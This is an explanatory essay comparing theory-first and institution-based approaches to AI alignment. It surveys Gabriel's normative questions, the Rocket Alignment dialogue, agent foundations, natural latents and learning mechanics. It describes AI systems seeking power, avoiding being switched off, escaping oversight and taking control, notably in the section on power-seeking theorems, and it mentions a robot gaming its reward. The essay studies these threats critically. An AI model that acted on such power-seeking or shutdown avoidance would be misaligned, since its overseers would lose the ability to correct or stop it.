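# Whether AI alignment should be studied like physics or like diplomacy

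## What it means to study alignment like physics or like diplomacy

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence system to act as certain people intend or value. Researchers disagree about which people, which of their wishes and, more fundamentally, what kind of problem alignment is. Some want a general theory of AI systems, with definitions, theorems and laws like those physicists have for matter and motion. Others look at the same systems and see many parties with different interests, who will need bargaining, rules and institutions. An institution here is a lasting set of rules with some means of enforcing and revising them, such as a court, a technical standard or a treaty. For these researchers, the closest model is diplomacy. The comparison between physics and diplomacy combines several disputes that are easier to judge separately.

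A robot vacuum cleaner shows how both views arise. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network that received a reward for speed and a penalty whenever the front bumper hit something. The Roomba started driving backwards. It was running on a *trained network*, an AI model whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numerical parameters on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. The programmer's *alignment target*, the thing he wanted the network to respect, was an undamaged living room. The score he supplied was a substitute for that target, and the Roomba drove backwards because the two differed.

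How a cleaning robot's rewards turn into behaviour is a puzzle that a good enough theory might settle. But the robot might work in a shared flat where one tenant works nights and sleeps until two, another wants the floors done by noon, and the landlord, who paid for the robot, wants it to report scratches in the parquet. No theory of reward can determine whose wishes count, so the tenants have to talk.

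Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls these the technical part of the problem (how to encode a purpose so that the system reliably acts on it) and the normative part (which purpose to encode). Even for a single user, he lists six possible targets: the person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what behaviour suggests the person wants), informed preferences, interests, and values. These can easily differ. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, someone may click on a link and gain nothing from it, so a system designed to get clicks can serve that person badly.

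Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that we can solve the technical problem of alignment first and then load whatever values people settle on. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has the same structure as moral theories that tell us to maximise some good. He expects it to fit those theories more easily than theories of rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, makes the related point that a goal one training method can express readily may be highly unnatural under another. Neither presents this as an established result. If they are right, the choice of training method limits which values are available before anyone begins to negotiate, so researchers cannot settle the technical questions first and leave the values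 for later.

### Three questions inside the comparison

On the physics view, an alignment researcher usually studies a single artificial mind, while on the diplomacy view the subject is relations among many parties. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that anyone who uses the word "alignment" needs to say what is being aligned and with what. They describe three common pairs of answers. *Task reliability* matches a system's measurable behaviour to its developers' intentions. *Takeover avoidance* concerns what a future and far more capable system would optimise for, and whether that would lead it to seize control from people. *Social judiciousness* judges the deployed system and its surroundings together against some outside standard of social good. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers asked, but leaves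 its users addicted or polarised, succeeds at task reliability and fails at social judiciousness. Much of the older research avoided such conflicts by focusing on simpler cases. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), discussion had centred on one system and one operator, partly because the technical difficulties were large enough already.

Physicists prove and measure, while diplomats draft rules, bargain over them, and revise them when they fail. The subject being studied does not determine which method to use. Social choice, the mathematical study of turning many people's preferences into one decision, proves theorems about a many-party problem, and a company can govern a single model by written principles and audits, rewriting the principles when they work badly. The choice does depend on how much harm a first mistake could do, because revision works only where there is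 a second chance. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* describes an imagined world, "Adversaria", in which capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. A safeguard there has to hold in the worst case, so good average behaviour counts for little and the argument for deep theory is strong.

The two approaches also differ on what would count as success. Sharpe's *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* (2025) treats alignment as something to be maintained, like a peace, rather than settled once, like a theorem. Nobody expects a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability", Sharpe writes, because stability and happy marriages are "conditions that are managed, maintained, and negotiated on an ongoing basis". The essay gives two reasons. First, there is no single "we" in "AI that does what we want". Sharpe considers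 users, shareholders, democratic majorities, developers and objective morality, and finds serious problems with each. Second, what counts as aligned keeps changing, because people, the systems and everything around them change.

An AI system's actions may themselves shift the target of alignment by influencing the preferences people later use to judge it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift." For instance, years of dealing with AI agents might make people more willing to let them act on their own, so that people would accept a system they would once have judged to be overstepping.

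In response to Sharpe's essay, one reader asked whether an automated system that was generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating would not itself be the solution. The logic is fair, since a thermostat solves the problem of keeping a room at the right temperature even though the temperature needs correcting all day. But the same reader concedes that such a system would have to "win" against other systems, including humans, and that many people think it inadvisable to aim for this. Alignment could then be called "solved", but only by putting one very powerful negotiator in charge.

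Perhaps the word "solve" covers too many things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, separates solving the problem from avoiding it, handling it, solving it forever and solving it completely. In earlier notes under the same title, avoiding the problem means that nobody builds superintelligent agents, and one can handle it while forgoing the main benefits such agents could bring. Researchers who train models tend to treat alignment as a matter of degree. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A standard that rises with capability is closer to Sharpe's picture than to a theorem, but the work that improves alignment is still entirely technical.

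Großmann describes a problem with treating alignment as an unending task. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Everyone at the time would have called its behaviour aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, a judge who went by eventual consequences would have to call the same act misaligned in retrospect. Because this standard can explain any failure, it can't be used to predict one. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, as negligence law does when it judges an act by what people could have known when they acted.

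### Two kinds of physics and three kinds of diplomacy

"Like physics" can mean two different research programmes. A theorist can start from definitions of agents and goals and derive what must follow, or a researcher can measure many real systems and look for regularities, as Kepler found the shape of the planets' orbits in tables of observations decades before Newton derived it. Both approaches have been applied to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises for the measure. Großmann cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that optimising a stand-in for the true reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold, and experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which stronger optimisation of such a stand-in first raised and then lowered performance by the true standard. The proof applies to any system that meets its assumptions,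 including systems nobody has built yet. The experiments show where performance began to fall in particular networks, but it may begin to fall at a different point in others.

Comparing alignment research to physics can be a criticism. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* likened mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, to doing particle physics two hours before a nuclear reactor starts, in the hope of making it secure. A call for science can also take society into account. The Quanta Magazine column closes by asking for a broad scientific theory of intelligence, arguing that an intelligent machine's goals would probably have to develop, as ours do, out of a social and cultural upbringing.

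"Like diplomacy" is even looser. Sometimes the parties are people who disagree about what AI should do. Gabriel has this sense in mind when he says the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to discover the one true morality. Such disagreements also arise in small technical decisions. Großmann uses the example of Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who removed gender bias from a computer's representation of words. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the link between "queen" and "female". That choice is defensible, but it rests on their judgement, rather than a measurement, of which associations are harmful stereotypes.

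Sometimes the parties are companies and states, negotiating how fast and how carefully to build AI, and who may check. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with heavy investment in safety work and the political will for international coordination. The figure is one person's judgement, but it depends on both technical progress and agreement between governments.

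Sometimes the AI system is itself a party to the negotiation. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) calls for people and machines to adjust to each other, and Jha and colleagues mention critics who object to treating alignment as something humans impose, because that leaves people unable to learn from AI. Bargaining in the full sense also requires a system with something like interests and some reason to keep its word, as well as a tolerable balance of power. Sharpe would like humanity to be the much stronger party, like France in relation to Monaco, but thinks AI is more likely to hold that position.

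Success in one of these negotiations does not bring success in the others. Citizens may agree on good principles for chatbots while two companies race to build the next model, and a treaty that stops the race will not settle what a chatbot should say about abortion.

### Necessary and sufficient

Something is *necessary* for safety if there is no safety without it, and *sufficient* if nothing else is needed. Working brakes, for example, are necessary for a safe car but far from sufficient. In much of the dispute, one person argues that a theory is necessary and another replies that it would not be sufficient, and both may be right.

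Grietzer reconstructs a view, once popular around the University of California, Berkeley, that teaching an AI human values is in effect both necessary to prevent an AI takeover and sufficient for the future to go well. He rejects both claims. People can treat their friends with care without fully knowing what those friends value, so complete knowledge of someone's values does not seem necessary. It is not sufficient either, because a system might understand human values perfectly and not care about them.

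Großmann disputes the claim that alignment is sufficient. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) of AI agents built from models trained to follow the constitution, or written principles, of Anthropic's Claude. Organisations made up of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that present-day training is sufficient for groups, but they do not show how perfectly aligned agents would behave together. They also do not test the claim that alignment is necessary, which Großmann does not try to refute, since he calls alignment an important form of risk control.

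He treats his opponents' views more hastily. He cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, as saying that the only reasonable response to the danger of extinction is to stop AI development until the alignment problem is solved. He takes this to imply that development could then safely resume. The wording does lean toward that reading, but its plain meaning is only that a solution is necessary before development continues.

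*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues for oversight and ways to contest decisions, but acknowledges that agreeing on a fair procedure would not remove other sources of misalignment. A law that permits only controllable systems is of little use if inspectors can't tell which systems are controllable.

### From Wiener to contracts and institutions

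Alignment researchers still quote a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interrupt once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

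The rest of the article, which has had fewer readers, already contains both comparisons. Wiener expected disaster wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose without fully communicating what that purpose is, a description that could also fit failed diplomacy. He also considered the limits of theory. Von Neumann's game theory gives a complete account of noughts and crosses, he noted, but the machines that played draughts did not work from such a theory. They adjusted how they weighted moves based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them. War and business, he added, have no complete theory either.

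Alan Turing worried in 1951 that thinking machines might take control, and others occasionally raised the same worry in the following decades. It became a research programme in the 2000s and 2010s, through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the work of MIRI. MIRI's researchers wanted to work out the mathematics before the machines were built, as one would before launching a rocket. They took up agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems in general, whatever they are built from. One product was the "quantilizer", a design for an agent that is indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes and so does not push any single measure to its extreme. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people concerned with takeover. Academics and industry researchers then adopted it for other purposes,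 which is one reason it now has so many meanings.

In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a machine's reward to an employment contract. No contract lists every contingency, so people rely on courts, customs and shared norms to fill the gaps. A machine's reward is also incomplete, but the machine has none of these to rely on. Gabriel's paper on fair principles and a research agenda on cooperative AI by Allan Dafoe and colleagues followed in 2020. By 2026 Großmann was calling for funding to make institutions resilient as well as to train better models.

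None of this produced two organised camps. A citation study that Jha and colleagues discuss did find that researchers on AI ethics and researchers on AI safety mostly cite their own side. But those groups are divided by whether they focus on present harms or future catastrophes, and people in both use theorems and ask for laws. MIRI, the home of the theorists, wants a halt that no proof could bring about and that governments would have to agree on. An essay that OpenAI published in September 2026 promises further technical work on alignment and monitoring, and in the same sentence calls for broader intervention. Großmann, who thinks that alignment will never be solved, bases part of his case for institutions on mathematical proofs about what no computer can verify.

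## The case for working out a theory before the machines exist

Engineers made aeroplanes safe largely by studying crashes. Some alignment researchers think AI will not allow this, and that people need a theory of advanced AI before anybody builds it. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. The systems that could do irreparable harm do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them.
2. Once they exist, the first serious failure may be final, because a system that has taken control will not hand it back for repairs.
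3. Experiments on weaker systems may not carry over. The good behaviour of a model too weak to escape oversight is poor evidence about a model that could escape.
4. Whoever builds the first dangerous system therefore needs the right concepts beforehand, and the way to get them is to reason, mathematically where possible, about what such systems must be like.

The argument does not hold if serious failures are survivable, since developers could then learn from them as other engineers do. It also fails if weak systems resemble strong ones closely enough for developers to learn from the weak ones. Someone can also accept the danger and still doubt the remedy, because needing a theory does not guarantee that one exists.

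### Aiming at the Moon without calculus

The best-known statement of the case is *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky on MIRI's website. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes and the beginnings of rocketry but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, wants to point a "spaceplane" at the Moon and let the pilot steer. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at any celestial body. She thinks that until somebody does, it hardly matters whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches one.

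Beth's institute is trying to work out how fast an imaginary cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannon stands for the toy problems that MIRI worked on, such as how an agent could trust a successor it had designed.

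Alfonso plans to steer along the way, but Beth suspects that steering fins stop working at great heights, so a pilot could make small corrections to a good course but could not turn back from a bad one. This is another form of the worry about weaker systems, since a fin that passes every test in the air will still be useless where there is no air.

Beth wants to raise the chance of success above roughly 0%, not from 99% to 100%. A proof that a rocket would reach the Moon through a perfect vacuum wouldn't make success certain, because it leaves out wind and friction, though engineers might deal with those by adding jets. She also values mathematics because it keeps arguments rigorous. If a rocket is described only vaguely, its designer can answer any demonstration that it would miss by saying that his rocket won't do that.

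*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, another essay built on the same comparison, separates reaching the Moon from choosing where on it to land. Much of what concerns supporters of the diplomacy view would fall under choosing the landing site, which the theorists leave for later. Gabriel's doubt that the two tasks separate so neatly applies here too.

The dialogue is weak evidence because its readers know that calculus was there to be discovered, and nobody knows this about a theory of agents. Its lesson also depends on what knowledge is missing, as *an extended rocket alignment analogy* points out. Calculus alone would not have got a would-be astronaut in 1400 off the ground, because he also lacked chemistry, materials science, precision engineering and the habit of systematic research.

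### Mathematics about something real

Alex Altair, who does this work, describes it more plainly in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Mathematicians need not care whether their axioms describe anything, while scientists begin with something they can observe. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, powerful goal-directed systems, almost entirely by proving theorems. He finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help, and the suggestion that he run one sounds to him like asking why he hasn't soldered up a prototype.

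Altair's reason is that AI reverses the usual position of a scientist. A chemist sees what substances do and looks for the laws behind it. With AI, he argues, people already know the laws (the mathematics of computation and the workings of the learning algorithms) and want to know what will follow from them. He thinks more data would not help, because the answers are already implicit in what people know, as the truth of a conjecture is implicit in the axioms. He also wrote in August 2025 that existing models do not show the phenomenon he studies, a claim that needs to be checked again with every generation of models.

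Altair's main precedent is Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper set out the theory of computation before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair says that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and doubts that experiments resolved any of the problems Turing ran into. Readers challenged this history, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, about whether a mechanical procedure could settle every mathematical question. Altair admitted that he was not very confident. With that correction, the precedent still shows that a theory can come before the machine, but not that people can produce such a theory on purpose because they need it.

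He also cites the nuclear physicists, who got their first reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". This example only partly supports the case for theory first, because the physicists relied on experiments with weaker systems. Before Enrico Fermi's group built the first working reactor in Chicago, they measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. Those measurements carried over because a neutron behaves the same way in a small pile as in a large one. The case for theory first rests on doubt that experiments on weak AI systems will carry over to stronger ones. Altair's cosmologists are a better match because they cannot intervene in the early universe, although they can observe it with telescopes.

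### A fork with four endings

The most cited result of this kind of work is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which turned a common claim about AI risk into a theorem. Many writers had claimed that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Critics had answered that this projects human ambition onto machines.

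The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states, moves between states, and a numerical reward for being in each state. A *policy* is a rule that picks a move in every state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy earns more reward. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it immediately enters Off, an end state it can never leave. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose any of three other end states, A, B or C.

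Each of the four end states now gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. A far-sighted agent, which maximizes its average reward over an endless future, ignores rewards along the way and heads for the best end state. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four lie to the right, so the best policy goes right with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, the probability would be 99/100. This result comes only from counting the end states the agent could reach after each move, not from any dislike of Off.

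How often moving right is best depends on how far-sighted the agent is. An agent that cares only about the next state compares Off with the junction, and if the junction's reward comes from the same distribution, each move is best half the time. More generally, the agent gives each step a weight γ relative to the one before, from 0 for complete impatience up to 1. If all the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that right is best is exactly 1/2 + γ/4.

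Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent could expect from that state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. With uniform rewards, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. An agent that goes right is therefore seeking power in their sense.

The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and Off gets the largest number in only six of them. More generally, if the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, swapping the rewards of the matching states turns every assignment that favours left into one that favours right, so the assignments favouring left can never be a majority. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state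 and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including those that look nothing like the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to show that their definitions alone don't make optimal policies seek power. In one small world, moving north leads to more power than moving north-east (3/4 against 2/3), yet north is the best move with a probability of only 1/3, because going through a powerful state can be a detour.

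### From optimal policies to trained networks

The fork example relies on counting reward functions, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. If they give Off the highest reward, an optimal agent goes left every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that rewards that avoid bad power-seeking may be hard to write down.

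The larger gap is between an optimal policy and a trained network. An optimal policy is by definition the best for its reward function in every situation. Training selects only for high scores in the situations a network encounters, and many different networks can score equally well there. Reward shapes the network during training, but nothing guarantees that the finished network aims at reward. A network might turn right at every fork out of habit and do something quite different in an unfamiliar place.

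Turner and colleagues show that the formal measure of power can differ greatly from the power a learning agent has in practice. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a state with two easily found exits or to a state with three, two of which each require a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. The state with three exits usually offers more power by the formal measure. But an agent that learns by exploring would never find the hidden exits, so in practice it has more freedom in the state with two. Turner and colleagues also warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

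Later work narrowed the gap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that policies be optimal and assumes only that somebody can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its reward function. It shows that if most outcomes require power, most settings lead to power-seeking. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction holds for trained systems "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Researchers would have to study actual networks to find out how far learned policies do this, because it can't be derived from theorems about reward functions.

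Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also finds a gap between seeking power and causing a catastrophe. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The fork supports the first claim, that power is useful. It supports the second, that agents will pursue power, only for an agent that follows a single reward function to the end. It has no bearing on whether anyone gets hurt, because it contains nobody else, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand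 when power-seeking disempowers others.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that severe misalignment is unlikely. He told GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for good moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do with real opportunities. Thorstad's stronger point is that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal is nearly as severe as the catastrophe argument requires.

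*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a partial defence, concedes that the idea predicts nothing in many situations, because none of an agent's options clearly offers more power than the others. It argues that the idea should predict more where agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. That may well be right, but nobody would want to test the theory in those situations.

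The theorem has nevertheless made the debate more specific, as Beth wanted mathematics to do. People can now argue over which of its assumptions fails, and in which systems, instead of whether machines would be "ambitious".

### Concepts that two minds must share

Knowing what agents tend to do is of limited use if their concepts have no counterpart among ours. An instruction to protect people's health works only if something inside an AI system corresponds to health. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. They want a single condition that covers humans and AI systems, people from different cultures, and old scientific theories and their successors. The obstacle, made famous by the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that two models can make identical predictions and work quite differently inside.

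Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things they can both observe, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, or *latents*, and Bob's may look nothing like Alice's. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is *redundancy*, which requires that X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

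If you roll a die of unknown bias many times, the bias explains everything the rolls have in common, but no single roll reveals it. Any small patch of a bicycle in a photograph shows the bicycle's colour, but the patches may also share the lighting, so colour alone need not explain everything they have in common. Temperature can be found from any one part and also explains what the parts have in common, when the parts are well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. Each portion has the same temperature, and once you know it, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about another.

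Suppose two newspapers print the same football score but otherwise unrelated stories. The score is Alice's latent, while Bob may think in terms of goalscorers, injuries and the weather. If Bob's latents account for everything the two papers have in common, they must determine the score, because it appears in both. The conditions therefore guarantee that some function turns Bob's latents into Alice's, and she can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks. If Bob's latent is also natural, a function also turns Alice's latent into his.

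Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use the whole text of either newspaper as his latent, since either one trivially mediates between the two. His latent will determine Alice's concept in both cases only if each newspaper alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. Under Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions, no weaker condition would give her the guarantee. The results also hold approximately, so if the conditions nearly hold, Bob's latents leave only a little uncertainty about Alice's.

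But the theorem's assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob must agree in their predictions and in how they divide the observations, and in many situations no natural latent exists, even approximately. If one newspaper occasionally misprints the score at random, the exact guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also proves that a translation exists without giving any way to find it among a network's billions of parameters. No one yet knows whether concepts such as health or consent meet the conditions. Grietzer also observed that a system can understand human values perfectly without caring about them.

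### Whether anyone can check it

The longest reply to Altair came from an anonymous reader, a self-described outsider to AI safety, who argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Einstein's confidence in general relativity makes a good story partly because it is so unusual. For every simple set of rules that describes the world, countless equally neat ones do not, and we can tell them apart only by experiment. Computation may be a misleading precedent for the same reason, since it is one of the few intuitive ideas that turned out to have a clean mathematical form.

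The critic also disputed Altair's claim that he has nothing to experiment on. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and language models are easy to question. If a theory of agency has no consequences for either, the critic saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous machine, which is likely to be messier than the theory assumes. Another reader compared the field to string theory, which physicists also struggle to test because its distinctive effects appear only at extreme energies.

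In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, a commenter called aysja defended the theorists' record. Aysja argued that Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal, information theory and Turing's machines all began with thought. Most experiments fail too, so a count of failures is not an argument against theory alone, and a few conceptual successes may be worth more than many ordinary ones. The critic answered that these ideas were accepted only after scientists had tested them and discarded the mistaken ones.

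The critic is right about the examples, but they show only that a theory must eventually be tested by experiment, not that it must be tested in its first years. Altair made this distinction in his reply. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after a little over three years he had no theory to test, and he would not be surprised to need several more years.

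The discussion also produced a possible example of such a test. A reader interested in the foundations of learning had predicted that language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at a task derived from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simpler ones. Apparently they do. The reader describes the connection as very loose, but the prediction is at least about systems that exist.

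Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had earlier agreed with the critic. He had written that physics was a poor guide to intelligence, because sociologists and inventors make progress by trying things rather than by looking for elegant equations. In a comment on Altair's post, he said he had changed his mind dramatically and now thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. If he is right, theory may eventually also apply to the social questions that the diplomatic approach covers.

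### Running out of time

MIRI, which led this research for most of its history, ranked it below policy and public communication in a strategy update of January 2024. The institute had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe, and it began to argue for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its own results had contributed to this pessimism. Late in 2020, it had reported that a largely unpublished line of research, begun in 2017, had mostly failed.

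MIRI's policy of stopping developers until a theory of alignment is ready makes little sense unless its old argument for theory still holds. If developers could make AI safe by trial and error, nobody would need to stop them. MIRI can therefore doubt that the theory will arrive in time and still think it is needed.

The lack of time counts against relying on theory. Someone deciding where to put money or a career in 2026 has to consider what will be finished soon enough to use, and a result that arrives after the first dangerous system comes too late to protect anyone from it. The slow progress is also some evidence that agency has no theory as compact as that of computation, since one might have expected capable people to find more of such a theory in two decades. This evidence is weak because few people have tried, and Altair wants as many researchers on the problem as nuclear physics once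 had.

### What AI-written proofs would change

The researchers who work out the theory might not have to be human. AI systems can already write some mathematical proofs, including proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. If AI systems become able to produce such proofs easily and in large numbers, a shortage of mathematicians will be a weaker reason for giving up on theory.

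But Altair says he has to find the right concepts before he can prove theorems about them. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of "agent", but not that the definition fits the systems people are worried about. One of his readers illustrated the problem with the word *corrigible*, which describes an AI that lets people correct it. An empty command window for the programming language Python does whatever you tell it to, so a careless definition would make it a perfectly corrigible AI, and a theorem proving that would be correct but useless.

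Turner and colleagues faced the same choice with "power". An older measure, empowerment, scores a state by how much information an agent's actions carry about what the agent will observe some steps later. They rejected it because it gave equal scores to two states when one plainly allowed more control over the future. A proof could not have settled the question, so they looked at small cases and trusted their judgement about what "power" ought to mean.

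Quick proofs from an AI would still help theorists choose between definitions. A theorist who can see the consequences of fifty candidate definitions in a week will discard a bad one as soon as it implies something absurd about the Python window. But this speeds up only the work that follows the proposal of a definition, and Altair says that even more effort is wasted before the theorems than on them. Asking the AI to propose the definitions as well would raise a new difficulty, because people can check a machine's proof without trusting the machine but have no comparable way to check a definition of safety it proposes.

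### What would count against the view

Measurement could provide some evidence against the theory-first view. If researchers used experiments on each generation of models to predict the behaviour of the next, and their predictions stayed accurate even as models became able to evade oversight, the claim that weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones would be much weaker. The claim that the first failure is final would also be weaker if people contained serious failures, although a defender could always reply that the truly dangerous system had not arrived yet.

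Agents may also be hard to describe with a theory. Mateusz Bagiński, who was broadly sympathetic to Altair's post, suggested that they may be like other complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but mostly have to observe or simulate the system's behaviour. Or highly capable systems may fit the mathematical idea of an agent badly, as the anonymous critic thinks humans often do. In either case, the theorems would still be true but would have little to do with the danger.

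Particular theories can fail sooner. Natural latents, for example, would be a poor basis for translating between people and machines if researchers looked inside many networks for the concepts people care about and found that these rarely came close to satisfying mediation and redundancy. To answer the charge that a theory is untestable, a theorist could name such a result in advance. Altair says he can imagine finding out whether his theory applies to reality, but he needs the theory first.

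## The case for finding laws by measuring trained networks

Other researchers start with trained networks, which they can copy, take apart and retrain as often as they like. They look for regularities in how networks learn, and then for mathematics that predicts those regularities. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They want it to be the physics of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

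Few sciences have had such good access to what they study. Developers know a network's design, its data and the rule that adjusts its parameters, and they can record every number that changes during training. Simon and colleagues say the obstacle is complexity, because nobody can follow hundreds of billions of interacting parameters one at a time. But physicists can learn most of what they need about a gas from its pressure and temperature, without following each molecule. Learning mechanics would use similarly coarse quantities.

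One such quantity already has something like a law. A network's *loss* is its average error on its data. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, repeatedly moves the parameters a short way downhill on the loss. If the loss is a simple bowl with curvature S, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS. When η is 0.1 and S is 15, the factor is −0.5, so the parameter overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. When S is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The boundary between these two behaviors is S = 2/η, which is 20 here.

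Cohen and colleagues (2021) measured the greatest curvature of the loss in real networks and found that it rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. A simple bowl-shaped loss explains why 2/η is the threshold for instability, but not why training doesn't diverge there. Theorists later showed that overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, and their predictions of the path the parameters take closely match experiments. The clearest results are for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical for large models.

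*Scaling laws* are better known but less well understood. A network's final loss falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the steepness of that curve from the data and the network's design.

Neither law is about whether a network does what people want. Learning mechanics also aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to guarantee anything about the worst case. That is sensible for planning a training run but less suited to safety, because a model with a perfectly predictable average loss could still do something disastrous once in a million conversations.

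In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the argument for alignment more directly. Most current alignment methods change what a network learns from, by choosing examples or collecting human ratings. But networks that score equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere, and tests that resemble the training data will not distinguish them. Developers would need to know which of these networks training tends to produce.

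### When training prefers the simpler solution

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, has a formula for that choice. In simplified form it is:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the solution's average loss on each of them, and log is the natural logarithm. λ (lambda) measures the solution's effective complexity, and F is the *free energy*. Of two solutions, the one with the lower F is more probable given the data, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7.

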